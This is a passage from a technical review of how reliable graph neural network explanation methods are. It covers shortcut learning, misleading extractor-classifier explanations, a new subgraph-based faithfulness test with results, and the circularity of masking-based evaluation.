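Removal effects were also an imperfect standard, identifying the green nodes almost perfectly but doing much less well on triangles and digits. Attention trained to imitate removal effects came closer to the known answer than the removal effects themselves, perhaps because the targets came from the training graphs while the scores include larger and noisier test graphs. A masking test on this kind of attention would also be partly circular, because the weights were already trained to match removal effects.

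### Solving the task without the planted structure

A network may not have learned to use the planted pattern, as Nerini and colleagues objected. Llorente and colleagues add that scoring explanations against planted answers assumes the experimenter already knows what the network has learned, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, raises the same concern.

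The house pattern, for example, consists of a square and a triangle. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that a network nearly always makes the correct prediction from the whole house, the square alone, or the triangle alone. A faithful explanation might therefore highlight only the triangle.

*GNNInterpreter* (2022) confirmed such a shortcut by experiment. Its explanations suggested that a network was relying on partly correct features instead of the full planted pattern, House-X. The network then classified a large share of specially built graphs that lacked the pattern as House-X.

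A network can also ignore a planted pattern. Chaszczewicz describes a case where a network's bias terms make one class the default answer, so the network doesn't use that class's pattern. In that case, no method could correctly identify the pattern as the reason for the prediction.

### Explanations that hide what the network uses

In some graph networks, an extractor picks out a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier predicts from that subgraph alone. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, proved that several such networks can reach the best possible accuracy with explanations unrelated to the evidence the networks use, so this design does not guarantee faithfulness.

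In one example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if blue nodes are the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier translates the selected node's colour into an answer. The network is always right, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node.

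To check whether masking tests detect misleading explanations, Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained networks to produce them. In most cases, accuracy barely fell. For example, the accuracy of GSAT, which uses attention to select its explanation, fell from 80.6% to 79.6% on the MUTAG molecules. The table shows the percentage of GSAT's misleading explanations that each test rejected.

| Dataset | Keep only the explanation | Remove the explanation | Delete random edges outside it | New test |
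|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 49 |
| Digits | 65 | 38 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21 | 5 | 70 | 94 |
| Film reviews | 51 | 19 | 14 | 62 |

The colour example shows why tests fail. Suppose red is in the majority, so the explanation is the green node. If the experimenter keeps only that node, the graph has no red or blue nodes. The extractor treats a tie like a red majority and selects green again, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation passes the test. Deleting edges doesn't help either, because the network counts nodes.

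Removing the explanation can be even more misleading. Every graph has a green node, and the node carries no information about the label. But without it, the classifier lacks a signal it normally receives, so the output may well change. A masking test would then count the node as important. The start marker in Llama 3.1-8B posed the same problem.

The new test looks for the largest change in output over all graphs $G'$ that contain the explanation $R$ and lie within the original graph $G$:

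$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. A graph with the green node, the violet node and all the blue nodes but no red ones would expose the trick, because the extractor would switch to violet. In practice the test tries a sample of such graphs, 50 per explanation in the table. It can reject a faithful explanation if an altered graph is too unfamiliar, and it can't detect irrelevant nodes in an explanation that also includes everything relevant.

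Misleading explanations also arose in ordinary training. A network called SMGNN recognised digits with 87% accuracy while highlighting background patches, and the new test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. The test rejected only 2.4% of the explanations from GSAT, which highlighted the digits. On film reviews, the test rejected none of GSAT's explanations, but only because GSAT highlighted the entire graph, which always preserves the prediction but doesn't show which parts matter.

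### Masking as both competitor and judge

Occlusion measures importance by masking, and masking is also the usual way to decide which measure of importance is best. If the test deletes one edge at a time and records the fall in output, occlusion with the same kind of deletion gets a perfect score by definition. GNNExplainer has an advantage in tests that keep only the highest-ranked edges, because it chooses those edges to preserve the prediction. Gradients have an advantage when the network is nearly linear.

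Researchers who avoid planted answers tend to use masking instead. Llorente and colleagues objected to planted answers and judged methods by deleting neighbours in steps of 10%, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and recording how often the predicted class stayed the same. Guo and colleagues likewise judged gradients by masking edges.

The choice of masking can also change which explanation scores higher. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that, for some networks and graphs, two versions of the same faithfulness score can differ by the whole range of the scale. In one experiment, they replaced the part of the graph outside the explanation with part of another graph, and the networks LECI and GSAT scored 81 and 78. When they only deleted random edges outside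 the explanation, LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84.

They also found that common tests fail to detect irrelevant edges in an explanation. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, a score based on deleting a random share of the explanation rose only from 18 to 21, because each relevant edge has the same chance of deletion however many irrelevant ones accompany it. A score based on deleting a fixed number of edges fell from 54 to 34. A top-*k* test of attention has a similar weakness. If two of the five most attended edges are vital and the other three do nothing, masking all five has the same effect as masking the two.

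A perfect score is not always desirable either. Some networks are injective, meaning that different neighbourhoods always produce different node descriptions. Azzolin and colleagues proved that in such a network with $L$ layers, the only perfectly faithful explanation of a node's class is everything within $L$ steps of the node. This explanation is the same whatever weights the network has learned, so it reveals nothing about them. A useful explanation has to leave out inputs with small effects, and the experimenter has to decide which effects are small enough to ignore.

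The double role of masking is a problem only when the experimenter treats the removal effect as evidence of something else, such as which inputs informed the prediction. In the colour-counting network, masking could correctly show that the output depends on the green node, even though the decision came from the red and blue ones. If the experimenter wants to know the removal effect itself, occlusion measures it exactly for each edge, and attention weights and gradients estimate it with less computation.
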